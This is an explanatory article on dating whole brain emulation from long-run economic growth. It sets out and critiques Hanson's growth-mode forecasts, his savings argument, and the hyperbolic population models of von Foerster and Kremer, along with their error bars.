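# Dating whole brain emulation from economic growth: the forecasts, their inputs and their error bars

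## What is being forecast, and why anyone would use economic data to forecast it

Whole brain emulation, also called mind uploading, means copying a particular brain into software that behaves as the brain did. The economist Robin Hanson, who has studied its social consequences since the 1990s, calls the resulting program an "em". Nobody has yet emulated a human brain. One way to estimate when somebody will is to look at the technology involved, such as microscopes, models of brain cells and the price of computing. Hanson and a few others start instead from estimates of how fast the world economy has grown since prehistory. They observe that growth has become much faster at least twice, estimate when the next such change is due, and consider emulation a likely cause.

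### What an emulation is and what it needs

The working definition of emulation comes from Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a technical report that grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford. In their terms, a simulation reproduces what a system does, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of that behaviour, at some chosen level of detail. They describe a system as having a state x that changes by a rule f as inputs I arrive, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), with outputs O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system simulates the first if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within a tolerance. It emulates the first if it also follows the same rule f, allowing for a relabelling of the states.

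*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) keeps this distinction and illustrates it with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might write convincingly in the diarist's style, but it would probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

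Sandberg and Bostrom require only that an emulation stay within the range of what the original brain might have done under the same noise. They don't require an exact match because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so the smallest initial difference would make a brain and its copy diverge.

In an interview with the science writer John Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson said emulation requires scans with enough spatial and chemical detail, signal-processing models for every kind of brain cell, and cheap computers. The scan has to show which cells connect to which, and what type each cell is. Some of the fibres are 50 nanometres thick or less, and the Oxford workshop settled on a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. The largest piece of human brain that anyone has imaged finely enough to see its synapses measures about one cubic millimetre.

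Running an emulation from a brain scan also requires a model of how each type of cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. Hanson compares this to writing an emulator for an old computer, which can run old programs even if no one remembers how they work. On this view, an emulation needs no theory of memory or intelligence. This assumes what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that below some level of detail, finer events don't matter to what the brain does. They accept that emulation may be infeasible if the brain has no such level above the atomic. Zanichelli and colleagues also want recordings of activity in living brains, because anatomy alone doesn't determine many of the settings in the cell models.

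The processing power needed to emulate a brain depends on how detailed the simulation must be, and it rises steeply with each finer level of detail. In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants placed the required level somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and the chemistry inside parts of each cell.

Sandberg and Bostrom also rank degrees of success. One of the highest is an emulation that can fill a social role, for example by doing all the tasks of a job normally done by a human. They list consciousness and personal identity as separate achievements, and the economic argument requires neither, only that emulations can do such jobs.

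### The date of what?

A forecast of "brain emulation by 2070" could refer to the first working emulation of a human, to emulations cheap enough to replace workers, or to a visible jump in world economic growth. Years or decades may separate these events.

The first emulation is a laboratory result, whatever it costs. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson supposed that the first machine might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy only millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less. Emulations begin to replace workers at some point as the cost falls. Hanson's essay *Brain emulation economies* (2015) places that threshold where renting an emulation costs substantially less than a human subsistence wage. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) uses a rougher figure of about $1 million per emulation.

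How long emulations take to become cheap enough to compete for jobs depends on which requirement is met last. Sandberg assumes projects can spend up to $1 billion on computing, so if hardware comes last, the first emulation could cost a thousand times the competitive price. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, the price would take about twenty years to fall to the competitive level. If the cell models come last, computers may already be cheap enough for the first emulation to compete immediately.

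For growth to jump, factories must also produce enough emulations to matter relative to the human workforce, and the effect must be distinguishable from ordinary economic fluctuations. Growth history bears directly only on this jump. A forecaster who starts from growth history must subtract the delay between the first emulation and the jump to date the first emulation, while one who starts from laboratory progress must add that delay to date the jump.

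### World product, growth rate and doubling time

World product is the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. The World Bank's *Gross Domestic Product for World* puts it at $118.35 trillion for 2025, up 6% from $111.67 trillion for 2024. These figures are in current dollars, so higher prices and shifting exchange rates account for part of the rise. Growth forecasters want the change in real output, which the International Monetary Fund puts at 3.5% for 2025 and forecasts at 3.1% for 2026, according to the Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026).

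Doubling time expresses the same rate in years. For steady growth at a yearly rate g it equals ln 2 / ln(1 + g), which for ordinary rates is close to 70 divided by the percentage. At 3.5% a year:

70 / 3.5 = 20 years

An economy growing 3.1% a year doubles in nearly 23 years. Hanson's usual figure for the industrial era, a doubling every 15 years, implies growth of about 4.7% a year, which is faster than the world economy has grown recently.

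Doubling times make very different economies comparable. Hanson estimates that the farming economy doubled about every 900 years, growing less than 0.08% a year, which was too slow for anyone alive at the time to notice. An economy that doubled every month would be 4,096 times larger after a year. Hanson has roughly that growth rate in mind for the next jump, so he is trying to date a change far larger than a long boom.

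### Why distrust of engineering leads to growth history

A family can estimate how long its new kitchen will take by listing the jobs and adding up the days, or by asking how long other people's kitchens took. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called an estimate based on the details of the case an inside view and one based on similar past cases an outside view, and found that forecasts improve when people add the outside view to the inside one. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, applies this idea to the world economy, using estimates of world product that go back to 10,000 BCE and earlier.

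An engineering forecast of emulation is an inside view, and the people who make such forecasts acknowledge their weaknesses. Sandberg describes his own model as largely a combination of his guesses. He finds the step from scan to working model the hardest to put a date on, because nobody can tell which past projects it resembles until the work is too far along for the comparison to help. Sandberg and Bostrom had earlier noted that the technologies specific to emulation are the hardest to extrapolate, since few researchers work on them and there is little outside demand for them. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on the goal.

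Growth history lets a forecaster avoid technical questions, such as what scanning resolution emulation needs, and ask instead how long past eras of growth lasted. Hanson also argues that the world economy combines so many technologies that progress in any one of them hardly shows in the total. Between 1950 and 2003, he finds, no single invention had much visible effect on world product. Because the overall trend already includes the effects of thousands of surprises, it may be a safer guide than a schedule of technical milestones that one surprise could invalidate.

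The outside view leads to disputes over which past cases count as similar. Hanson's reference class is the handful of earlier moments when growth sped up. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, cites another writer who put the same kind of prediction in the class of beliefs in the coming of a new world, which has an alleged success rate of zero. Yudkowsky calls this exchange "reference class tennis". The complaint is fair, because the choice of class largely determines the forecast and statistics cannot settle that choice. Roodman claims less for the method. He sets the outside view against an inside view, hoping that any conflict between them will expose a mistake in one or the other.

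### The argument as a chain

The growth-based forecast has three premises:

1. World growth has jumped to a much faster rate before.
2. The timing of those jumps tells us something about the timing of the next.
3. Emulation is a likely cause of the next jump.

Few people dispute that the rate of economic growth has jumped in the past. Roodman counts at least two marked accelerations in the last 10,000 years, the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Hanson counts the same two, plus more speculative ones before them.

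The premise about timing needs a mechanism, since the two past jumps could have come when they did by accident. Hanson proposes the spread of innovations. He argues that societies grow by the fastest means they have of spreading new methods, and that each faster means becomes possible only when the economy reaches a certain size. Foragers needed dense and reliable food before they could settle, and farmers needed a fine division of labour before specialists could form networks. If size triggers each jump, the amount of growth in an era can be used to estimate roughly when the next will come, which Hanson puts within roughly a century.

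Hanson links the jump to emulation by first ruling out other causes. Farming, mining, energy, communications, transport and construction each make up a small share of a rich economy, so even a huge improvement in one of them would raise total output only a little. Labour has a much larger share. Wages take about two-thirds of all income in rich countries, and much of the remainder pays for labour indirectly. Labour also limits growth, because factories can build machines faster than societies can raise and train people to use them, so each extra machine adds less than the one before. An em is a file that runs on manufactured hardware, so a workforce of ems could grow as fast as the stock of machines. Extra machines would then no longer add less and less, and by ordinary growth theory the economy might double in a month or less.

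The dating of the jump is an outside view, but this last link, the choice of emulation as its cause, rests on a judgement about technology, which the method was supposed to avoid. Hanson guessed in IEEE Spectrum in 2008 that copying the brain was the best chance of reaching advanced machine intelligence within a century. That was well before today's AI systems, and Sandberg and Bostrom were already listing artificial intelligence among the technologies that might overtake emulation. In *Brain emulation economies*, Hanson writes cautiously of "a decent chance" that robots as smart as humans will bring the next era, with emulation as one way to make them. He told Horgan that a scenario with at least a one percent chance deserves a book, and that the emulation scenario meets that threshold.

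Doubts about the premises compound, so someone who gives each one a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all three together about a 34% chance. The premises can also fail separately. Growth might jump on schedule for a reason other than brain emulation, or a laboratory might emulate a brain in a year of ordinary growth.

### How to read a forecast date

Forecasters usually report a median, the year by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. Sandberg, for example, ran his model on 100,000 scenarios with different assumptions about the level of detail, the budget and the pace of research, and recorded when the last requirement was met in each. The median was 2064, with a quarter of the dates before 2053 and a quarter after 2080.

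Those dates cover only the scenarios in which emulation arrives. In 20% of Sandberg's runs, computers never became powerful enough. Across all the runs, the chance of emulation was therefore 40% by 2064 and passed 50% sometime between 2064 and 2080. When Sandberg used an older set of data on computer performance, the median became five years earlier, 2059, but the share of runs without emulation rose to 51%. The second forecast looks more optimistic if you compare only the medians, even though its overall chance of emulation never rises above 49%. Sandberg warns against treating either the 20% or the 51% as a serious estimate of whether emulation is possible.

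A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the actual outcome with a stated probability. The span from 2053 to 2080 is a 50% prediction interval, so under the model the true date, if there is one, is as likely to fall outside it as inside. A prediction interval is wider than the range around an estimated average because single outcomes vary around the average. A commuter who has timed 500 journeys knows the average to within seconds, but tomorrow's train may still be ten minutes late. The next growth jump is also a single outcome, and forecasters have only a handful of earlier jumps to go on.

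The medians are also for different events. Roodman's preferred model of world product has a median of 2047 for the year his fitted curve reaches infinity, a sign of growth so fast that the trend must break. Sandberg's median of 2064 is for the first emulation. Someone who believes that emulation will set off the growth explosion can't accept both medians, because they put the explosion seventeen years before the first emulation.

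## The view that growth comes in distinct eras and a new one is due within about a century

A forecaster can date the next jump in growth by counting how many times the economy doubled in each earlier era and assuming that the present era will last for a similar number of doublings. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) applies this method to estimates of world output going back two million years. Hanson calls each era a growth mode, a long period in which output grows at a roughly constant exponential rate. The figures below come from the May 2000 revision. Later versions differ, for instance on how fast output would grow in the next era.

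### Two million years of estimated output

Nobody recorded world output until the last century or two, so Hanson used a series that the economic historian Brad De Long had built from population estimates. Through most of history people lived near subsistence, and extra output mostly went to supporting more people. De Long assumed a linear relation between the population growth rate and output per person, and used it to estimate output from population. According to *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, an essay from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, Hanson was the first to study output over such a long span, where others had studied population.

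Hanson discarded De Long's figures for dates before 10,000 BCE, which came from one author's speculations forty years earlier. He replaced them with two newer population estimates, ten thousand people in 2 million BCE and half a million at a date he set at 750,000 BCE. The finished series has 54 points, each measuring world output as the number of people it could support at subsistence.

Those two prehistoric points largely determine the oldest human era. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson puts the population at about 4 million when farming began. Growing from 10,000 to half a million takes 5.6 doublings, an average of one every 221,000 years. Growing from half a million to 4 million takes three more, an average of one every 247,000 years. These doubling times are close, so it is reasonable to infer steady growth. But three population figures can't rule out long booms and crashes in between, and the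 geneticists and anthropologists who made the earliest estimate said only that they couldn't reject exponential growth.

### Adding exponentials together

Suppose one bank account holds £1,000 and earns 1% a year, and another holds £1 and earns 10%. For the first forty years the total grows by little more than 1% a year, because nearly all the money is in the slow account. The fast account overtakes the slow one after about 81 years, and before long the total is growing at close to 10% a year, even though neither account's rate has changed.

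Hanson's simpler model likewise treats world output as a sum of terms of the form k × 2^(t/D), where t is the date, D is a mode's doubling time and k sets its size. He chose the values that minimised the squared errors in the logarithm of output, so that a 10% error counts the same whether the economy is small or large.

The four-term model had an average error of 1.8%, and a three-term model fit visibly worse. The best hyperbolic curve, on which growth accelerates until output becomes infinite, had an average error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004. Most of the four-term model's error came from swings lasting 500 to 1,500 years, which none of its terms describes. Hanson also judged the fit by eye, and a commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity* notes that he never systematically addressed how to measure the quality of the fit.

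The table gives the results for the sum and for a second model, described below, that combines three modes by a different formula.

| Mode | Doubling time, sum of four | Doublings of output, sum of four | Doubling time, combination of three | Doublings of output, combination of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | about 16 | 34 million years | about 16 |
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 8.7 | 224,000 years | 8.9 |
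| Farming | 860 years | 7.5 | 909 years | 7.6 |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 3.2 | none | none |
| Industry | 15 years | over 6.3 by 2000 | 6.3 years | over 9.2 by 2000 |

Hanson counts an era's doublings by comparing output at the end of the era with what the earlier modes alone would have produced by then. Farming's 7.6 doublings therefore mean that output at the end of the farming era was about 190 times what hunting alone would have produced.

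The row for animal brains tracks brain size rather than economic output. Hanson used fossil evidence that, from about 550 million years ago, the mass of the largest animal doubled every 70 million years and brain volume relative to body size doubled every 50 million. Together these rates imply that the size of the largest brain doubled every 34 million years. He includes this growth because an economy of human-like creatures could not begin until brains reached human size, though he concedes that brain size doesn't translate directly into world product.

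The 58-year mode, the largest term from 1730 to 1903, is harder to justify. Hanson could find no natural interpretation for it and suspected that it appeared only because a plain sum of modes switches from farming to industry more abruptly than the world did.

### A formula that lets eras blend

To allow for slow and fast transitions, Hanson replaced addition with a formula that economists use for inputs that can partly replace one another, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) form:

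C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the output of the old mode, y is the output of the new one, and the power a sets how they combine. When a is 1, C is the sum of x and y. As a becomes very large, C approaches whichever of x and y is larger, so the economy switches to the new mode instantly. As a falls towards 0, the switch slows without limit. For three modes, Hanson combines hunting with farming and then combines the result with industry, using a separate power for each step.

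The combined economy's growth rate is an average of the two modes' growth rates, weighted by x^a and y^a. When a is small, these weights are closer to equal, so a new mode speeds up growth while it is still small, and the old mode slows growth long after the new one has outgrown it.

Hanson's best fit has a = 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and a = 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. At a = 0.094, industry's weight takes about 430 years to rise from 10% to 90%. It would take about 40 years under plain addition with the same doubling times.

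Hanson reads powers above 1 as a sign that the modes replace each other and powers below 1 as a sign that they reinforce each other. Farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, which fits a sharp transition. Better farming freed workers for industry, and industrial techniques spread to farms, which fits a gradual one.

He prefers the combination to the sum. The two have the same number of free parameters, and the combination fits only slightly better, with a total squared error 8.5% smaller. Its larger advantage is that it needs no unexplained 58-year mode.

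Oddly, industry in this combination doesn't overtake the older modes until 2020. The programmer Hal Finney, who read a version of the paper that gave the date as 2019, told Hanson in March 2000 that he had at first taken it for a typing error. Farming had long since become a small part of rich economies, so much of what people call industry and services has to count as the "old" mode. The date also implies that growth was still speeding up in 2000, from a doubling every 15 years or so towards one every 6.3. In 2020 the model's economy doubles every 12.5 years, or grows by 5.7% a year, well above the world's actual growth of 3.5% in 2025.

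### Why growth might come in eras at all

Hanson considers several explanations for why the economy, if it could grow a hundred times faster, didn't do so earlier. The simplest is that each faster way of growing requires a minimum scale.

His later account focuses on how innovations spread. It starts with genes, which spread them very slowly. Once primates had large enough brains, they could copy one another's behaviour, and useful methods began to accumulate within a culture. Farmers stayed in one place, so they could build up equipment and trade over longer distances, which spread methods further. Networks of specialists followed, including the early scientific societies.

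Scientific publishing seems to support the last step, though Hanson calls the evidence weak. The number of journals has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when world product still took about a century to double. A small activity inside the old economy was already growing at roughly the pace that the whole economy would later reach. But the match depends on what one counts, since "important" discoveries doubled every 20 years and the number of American engineers every 10. Hanson also points out that many things grow faster than the economy for a while and nearly all slow down when they run into its limits, so someone in 1750 would have had little reason to single out journals.

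A version that includes chance helps explain why Hanson measures eras in doublings rather than years. Suppose the rate of attempts to find a faster growth mode is proportional to the size of the economy. If the economy doubles steadily, about half of all attempts ever made fall within the latest doubling. A breakthrough that needs a given number of attempts will therefore tend to come when the economy is near a particular size, and a few extra centuries of small-scale farming hardly change that size.

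Neither version explains why the required sizes should be evenly spaced, though the forecast depends on that regularity as much as on the eras themselves. For example, farming might need an economy 400 times larger than the first human one, and the next mode might need one a million times larger than the economy of 1800. Hanson acknowledges this gap in IEEE Spectrum, writing that the number of doublings may be similar "for some as yet unknown reason".

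Archaeologists can check some consequences of the idea of eras. In his blog post *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson says that growth should have sped up smoothly from about 100,000 years ago until farming reached nearly full speed about 5,000 years ago. He contrasts this with the view that human behaviour went through a comparable revolution around 50,000 years ago. As evidence for his view, he cites a study that dated stone-tipped spears 200,000 years earlier than archaeologists had thought, and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan full of objects typical of much later villages. These finds count against a sudden revolution, but they are hard to reconcile with his own fit. With a = 2.4, farming's weight rises from a tenth to nine-tenths in about 2,400 years, which is fast compared with a 95,000-year build-up.

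### From doublings to dates

Hanson estimates a date from past eras by assuming that each era's number of doublings is a random draw from the same distribution. Each past era is therefore one sample of how long the present era might last. He applies this method to both models and, for the combination, counts doublings in two ways.

| Era used for comparison | Sum of four | Combination, growth in total output | Combination, growth of the leading mode |
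|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed 58-year mode | 1963 | none | none |
| Farming | 2032 | 1976 | 2067 |
| Hunting | 2066 | 1996 | 2075 |
| Animal brains | 2162 | 2072 | 2120 |

The last column is the easiest to reproduce. Farming was the leading mode from 4856 BCE until 2020, which at 909 years per doubling makes nearly 7.6 doublings. If industry leads for the same number, at 6.3 years each:

2020 + 7.6 × 6.3 ≈ 2067

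Hunting made 8.9 doublings while it led, and animal brains made 16, which give 2075 and 2120 by the same sum.

The middle column shows how far industry has raised output above what farming and hunting would have produced without it. By 2000 this came to more than 9.2 doublings, compared with 7.6 for farming and 8.9 for hunting. On this count the next era should have begun in 1976, going by farming, or 1996, going by hunting, and only the comparison with brains gives a future date. Hanson thus gets either 1976 or 2067 from the same model, data and past era, depending on whether he counts from when industry first adds to output or from when it takes over.

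In the model that sums four growth modes, the mode that doubles every 15 years became dominant in 1903. A rough estimate counting from that year has this mode ending in about 2015 if it lasts 7.5 doublings, as farming did, or in about 2143 if it lasts 16, as brain growth did. Hanson's dates are 17 and 19 years later, respectively, partly because he counts only growth beyond what the earlier modes would have produced, and those modes also keep growing.

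The ten dates run from 1963 to 2162. Three had already passed when Hanson wrote, and none falls between 1996 and 2032. He treats them as samples and assigns them no probabilities. Because they are estimated from so few eras, any realistic interval has to be wide.

Hanson uses the same reasoning to estimate how fast the next era would grow. The doubling time fell from 909 years under farming to 6.3 years under industry, a 144-fold cut. Another cut of that size would bring it to 2.3 weeks. A cut as large as the one between hunting and farming would bring it to 1.3 weeks, and one as large as that between brain growth and hunting would bring it to 2.1 weeks. Hanson calls this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". But the precision depends on his choice of model. In the sum of four growth modes, where the mode with a 58-year doubling time splits the industrial revolution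 into two smaller jumps, the estimates run from about 18 days to four years.

He also works through an example in which the new mode first shows up in 2041, when it raises the growth rate by 6% of its usual value, say from 5% to 5.3%. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did between 2 million BCE and 2040.

As a check, Hanson refitted both models to the data up to 1900 and compared their forecasts with the next hundred years, in which output grew 37-fold. The sum of four forecast 35-fold growth. The combination, which he prefers, forecast only 22-fold growth, mainly because it put industry's takeover in about 2060 instead of 2020. Its estimate of industry's doubling time barely changed, from 6.3 years to 6.4. He concluded that the method is less reliable on timing than on growth rates. The timing error matters a lot for dating because a 40-year delay in the takeover delays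 every entry in the table's last column by about 40 years. The success of the sum of four is also less impressive because Hanson already knew how the twentieth century had gone when he chose what kind of model to fit.

### How the forecast changed between 1998 and 2016

Hanson's first forecast gave an earlier date than any of his later ones. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a short message to a mailing list in June 1998, Hanson (1998) wrote that the economy might move to a faster mode "within the next 50 years or so", with a new doubling time of between a month and four years. By March 2000, in a message headed *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, he had moved the transition to some time in the next century.

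Hanson's confidence also varied between versions. In the May 2000 revision, he found it "hard to escape the conclusion" that a dramatic change was likely within a century, if one took the model seriously and expected the next transition to resemble past ones. In the abstract of the December 2000 version, he wrote that the history "weakly suggests" a new mode might appear in that time. Between the two versions, the new mode's expected doubling time fell from weeks to days.

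Robin Hanson's essay *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* (2004) allowed at most about seven more doublings of the economy before the next era, which he took to mean seventy years. In IEEE Spectrum in 2008, he counted nine doublings for hunting, seven for farming and ten so far for industry, and concluded that a transition seemed "already overdue". When he instead compared industry with the 16 doublings of brain growth, he expected the next transition "by around 2075".

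That date doesn't follow from the doubling time of 15 years that he gives in the same article. At that rate, six more doublings would take 90 years and end in 2098. The seventy years in the 2004 essay likewise allow only ten years per doubling. Both forecasts make sense if growth is still speeding up towards a doubling every six years, as it does in the combination model. In that model, the same comparison with brains gives 2072. At the growth rate of 2025, each doubling would take 20 years, and six doublings from 2008 would end in 2128.

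The date of 2075 therefore depends on using animal brains as the comparison and expecting industrial growth to speed up. The first choice is hard to defend as part of a general pattern, because the number of doublings looks similar from era to era only if the list of eras is kept short. Hanson also suggests an earlier era in which the universe expanded, and by his own account the universe has barely doubled once. His later post, *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, adds an era of growing genomes before the era of growing brains.

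The magazine's opening sentence also overstated Hanson's confidence. In print, he expects the economy of his readers' grandchildren to follow a break more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions. He later wrote on his blog that this was a bit too bold, and that in the last draft he sent, he had written only that the economy "may follow" a break "just as dramatic" as those two.

In *The Age of Em*, his 2016 book about a society of brain emulations, Robin Hanson no longer gave a year for the next era. He wrote that if the pattern continues, a new era will begin some time in the next century or so, and within about five years the economy could go from its current growth rate to doubling every few weeks or months. He called these predictions fantastic and warned that they rest on a few data points and on regularities that nobody understands well. He also guessed that the first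 robots able to replace human workers wholesale would be emulations, arriving within about a century.

The book also compares eras by how many people were born in each. Hanson estimates that about 20 billion people have been born since 1750, and that 50 to 100 billion were born between the start of farming and 1750. He treats these as similar amounts. A forecaster who took the comparison literally would conclude that most of the industrial era's births are still to come, although the era's end is already overdue when measured by doublings of output.

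The forecast became harder to test as it grew vaguer. One reader of *Testing My Growth Model* complained that "within a century or so" is a weak prediction, because if growth took off in 2130, hardly anyone who remembered the forecast would still be alive.

### A separate forecast from savings

In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, published in the same month as his first announcement, Hanson (1998) made an argument that pointed to a date about a century later. He asked how much of the world's capital is used to make more capital, rather than looking at eras, and he counted skills and knowledge as capital along with machines.

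Hanson's model has three main parts. Savers want a return that compensates them for waiting, and a higher one if they expect to be richer later, when an extra pound will matter less to them. With his standard values, they require 3% plus the growth rate of consumption per person. Investors collect only a share of what their projects produce, because other people copy their ideas. Total growth equals the fraction of capital devoted to making more capital times the full return on that capital.

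If S is that fraction divided by the share of the return that investors keep, the equations combine into:

total growth = S × (p − n) / (1 − S)

Here p is the rate at which people discount the future, 3% a year, and n is population growth, which Hanson put at 1.4%. He estimated S at 68% for 1995, which gives total growth of 3.4%. If S rose to 90% and nothing else changed, growth would be 14% a year. At 99% it would be about 158%, because the denominator would be close to zero.

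Hanson estimated S at 13% in 1750, 34% in 1825 and 50% in 1905. If S kept rising in a straight line, it would be close to 100% in about 2150. The early estimates rest on little evidence, since the figures for 1825 come from seven countries and those for 1750 from two. He calls the 1750 estimate of growth per person very crude. Reaching 100% wouldn't be enough by itself. Investment would also have to keep benefiting people other than the investors, and new technology would have to keep supplying profitable projects as fast as the economy grew.

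In this argument, growth speeds up as many technologies slowly accumulate. Hanson doubted that any single invention could raise growth across the whole economy, because it would have to raise the return on the worst project that anyone in the world still funds. If an invention makes only some projects more profitable, investors race to be first and start as soon as a project promises an ordinary return, which uses up the extra gain. Other costs also limit an invention's effect. Even if generating electricity cost almost nothing, consumers would still pay for delivery, which is most of the price they pay now.

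Hanson had thought the change to a new era too large for any single technology to bring about, which is awkward for anyone who expects emulation to set off the next one. Finney raised this problem in 2004 when he passed Hanson's essay on to a mailing list. The essay contains part of an answer, since machines that replaced workers would cut costs in almost every project, including the worst. In the savings paper, Hanson had asked anyone who proposed such a technology to explain in standard economic terms why it would meet his conditions.

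## The view that growth accelerates continuously and points to the middle of this century

Other researchers prefer a single accelerating curve, although it fitted Hanson's data much less closely than his separate eras did. They think growth has been speeding up all along, and they look for the date at which the curve becomes infinite. Roodman treats the agricultural and industrial revolutions as "gentle undulations" around the trend. He points out that Hanson's eras would also add up to a singularity if they kept arriving, each faster than the last.

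### How a curve can reach infinity

An economy grows exponentially if its growth rate is the same at every size, and hyperbolically if the growth rate rises with size. The simplest equation for hyperbolic growth is

dy/dt = s × y^(1+B)

Here y is the size of the economy or population, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly size affects growth. Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate:

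g = s × y^B

If B is 0, growth is exponential. If B is 1, an economy that doubles in size also doubles its growth rate, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 100 years, the next takes 50 and the one after that 25. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 200 years, at which point output is infinite.

The same equation gives the time left until the explosion date. When y grows by 1%, y^B grows by about B%, so the growth rate itself grows at the rate B × g:

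dg/dt = B × g²

It is easier to follow 1/g, which changes at a constant pace:

d(1/g)/dt = −(1/g²) × dg/dt = −B

So 1/g falls by B every year, and growth becomes infinite when it reaches zero:

time left = 1 / (B × g)

At 2% annual growth, for example, 1/g is 50 years. If B is 0.5, this value falls by half a year each year and reaches zero after 100 years.

If the growth rate g stays constant, the time left does too, so the explosion date moves back by one year every year. If g falls, the date moves back faster.

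### The forecast for 13 November 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, three electrical engineers at the University of Illinois, fitted this kind of curve to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ. The curve typically came within about 7% of the estimates. It reached infinity late in 2026, give or take 5.5 years, and the engineers put the date in their title as Friday, 13 November. According to *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), they chose the exact day as a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday. They wanted to show that the trend could not continue, and did not expect an infinite number of people.

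They also calculated how accurately earlier rulers could have made the same forecast with the evidence of their time. Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, so the forecast seemed to be getting steadily more reliable.

For decades the population was larger than the curve predicted. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published a follow-up in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026*, found that it was still ahead in 1994. Yet *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) says the divergence from the curve was evident from the late 1970s. These accounts are compatible because growth fell behind the curve before the population did. By about 1980 the population was growing more slowly than the formula predicted, but its lead lasted until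 the mid-1990s. For 2019 the formula gives 23 billion people, about three times the actual 7.6 billion.

The engineers' fit implies a B of about 1.01. The table combines that value with actual growth rates to show how the explosion date moved. The rates for the three decades come from *Population Growth and Technological Change* by the economist Kremer (1993), and the rate for 2019 comes from Roodman. For each decade, the table counts from the middle year.

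| Period | Population growth per year | Years left | Explosion date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 2.02% | 49 | 2014 |
| 1970s | 1.86% | 53 | 2028 |
| 1980s | 1.81% | 55 | 2040 |
| 2019 | 1.0% | 99 | 2118 |

The forecast still looked accurate in the 1970s, but over the next 44 years the projected date moved 90 years later. On 13 November 2026, the date originally forecast for the population explosion, about eight billion people were alive and the explosion was further away than it had been in 1960. At a growth rate of 0.8%, it would be 124 years away.

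The same method gives different dates when fitted to different data. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) notes that figures for world product from year 1 to 1973 would have put an "economic doomsday" on 23 July 2005. *Hominid evolution* (2010), which fits population back to the Palaeolithic, gives a date of about 2040.

### More people, more ideas

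The curve may still have described the past correctly, even though its predicted date failed. Kremer's explanation of why it would have starts from what economists call the nonrivalry of ideas. Inventing a better plough takes the same effort whether a hundred farmers use it or a hundred million. A larger population has more potential inventors, and everyone can use what they invent.

Kremer turns this into a model with two parts. In the first, each person has the same chance of inventing something, so technology grows at a rate proportional to population:

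growth of technology = r × P

where P is population and r is research productivity per person. The second part is the Malthusian assumption that technology limits how many people can live. Output is A × P^α, where A is the level of technology. The power α is below 1 because the amount of land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less than the one before. Whenever technology raises income per person above a certain level, population grows until income falls back. For each 1% improvement in technology, population therefore rises by 1/(1 − α) percent. Kremer's generous estimate of 1 − α, the share of output that goes to land, is one-third, so 1% better technology supports about 3% more people.

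Putting the two parts together gives

growth of population = r × P / (1 − α)

This is the hyperbolic equation with B equal to 1. More people produce more ideas, better ideas raise output, and the extra output feeds more people.

Kremer tested the prediction on population estimates going back a million years. Population growth was about half a percentage point faster for each additional billion people. His estimates of B ranged from 0.91 to 1.43, depending on how he weighted the data and whether he ended the series in 1960 or 1980.

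Two series that both rise over time can match without one causing the other. Technology might, for instance, have sped up independently of population. Kremer replies that in such a model, a doubling of technology would have to raise its growth rate eightfold to match the population record. Technology did double after the Second World War, but its growth rate did not increase nearly eightfold.

He also found a natural experiment. Around 10,000 BCE, melting ice raised the seas and cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from the Old World and from one another. If more people produce more ideas, larger regions should have advanced faster. In 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas with their cities and calendars, then Australia, and then Tasmania, whose people lacked the boomerang, the spear-thrower and fire-making. The people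 of Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after losing contact. If technology were unrelated to population, the five regions would have a 1 in 120 chance of ranking in order of size.

The model ranks the regions' population densities correctly but gets the amounts wrong. When Kremer set it to match the Old World's density in 1500, it gave 0.06 people per square kilometre in the Americas, about a sixth of his estimate of the actual density. He suggests that differences in land quality and errors in the starting figures may explain part of the gap, but that his simple equations may also contribute.

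### How rising incomes broke the loop

Kremer's simple model assumes that population adjusts to better technology at once, but real populations can grow only so fast. Once technology improves too fast for population to keep up, income per person rises, and above some level of income people have fewer children. Kremer's possible reasons include that parents' time becomes more valuable and that they invest more in education. His fuller model therefore predicts that population growth will rise, peak and then fall as people become richer, even without famine or environmental collapse.

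Birth rates have followed this pattern. Roodman cites United Nations figures that show average births per woman falling from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot had proposed a "peoplo-stat", a deliberate policy to hold the average family to just over two children, and families have since shrunk most of the way to that size.

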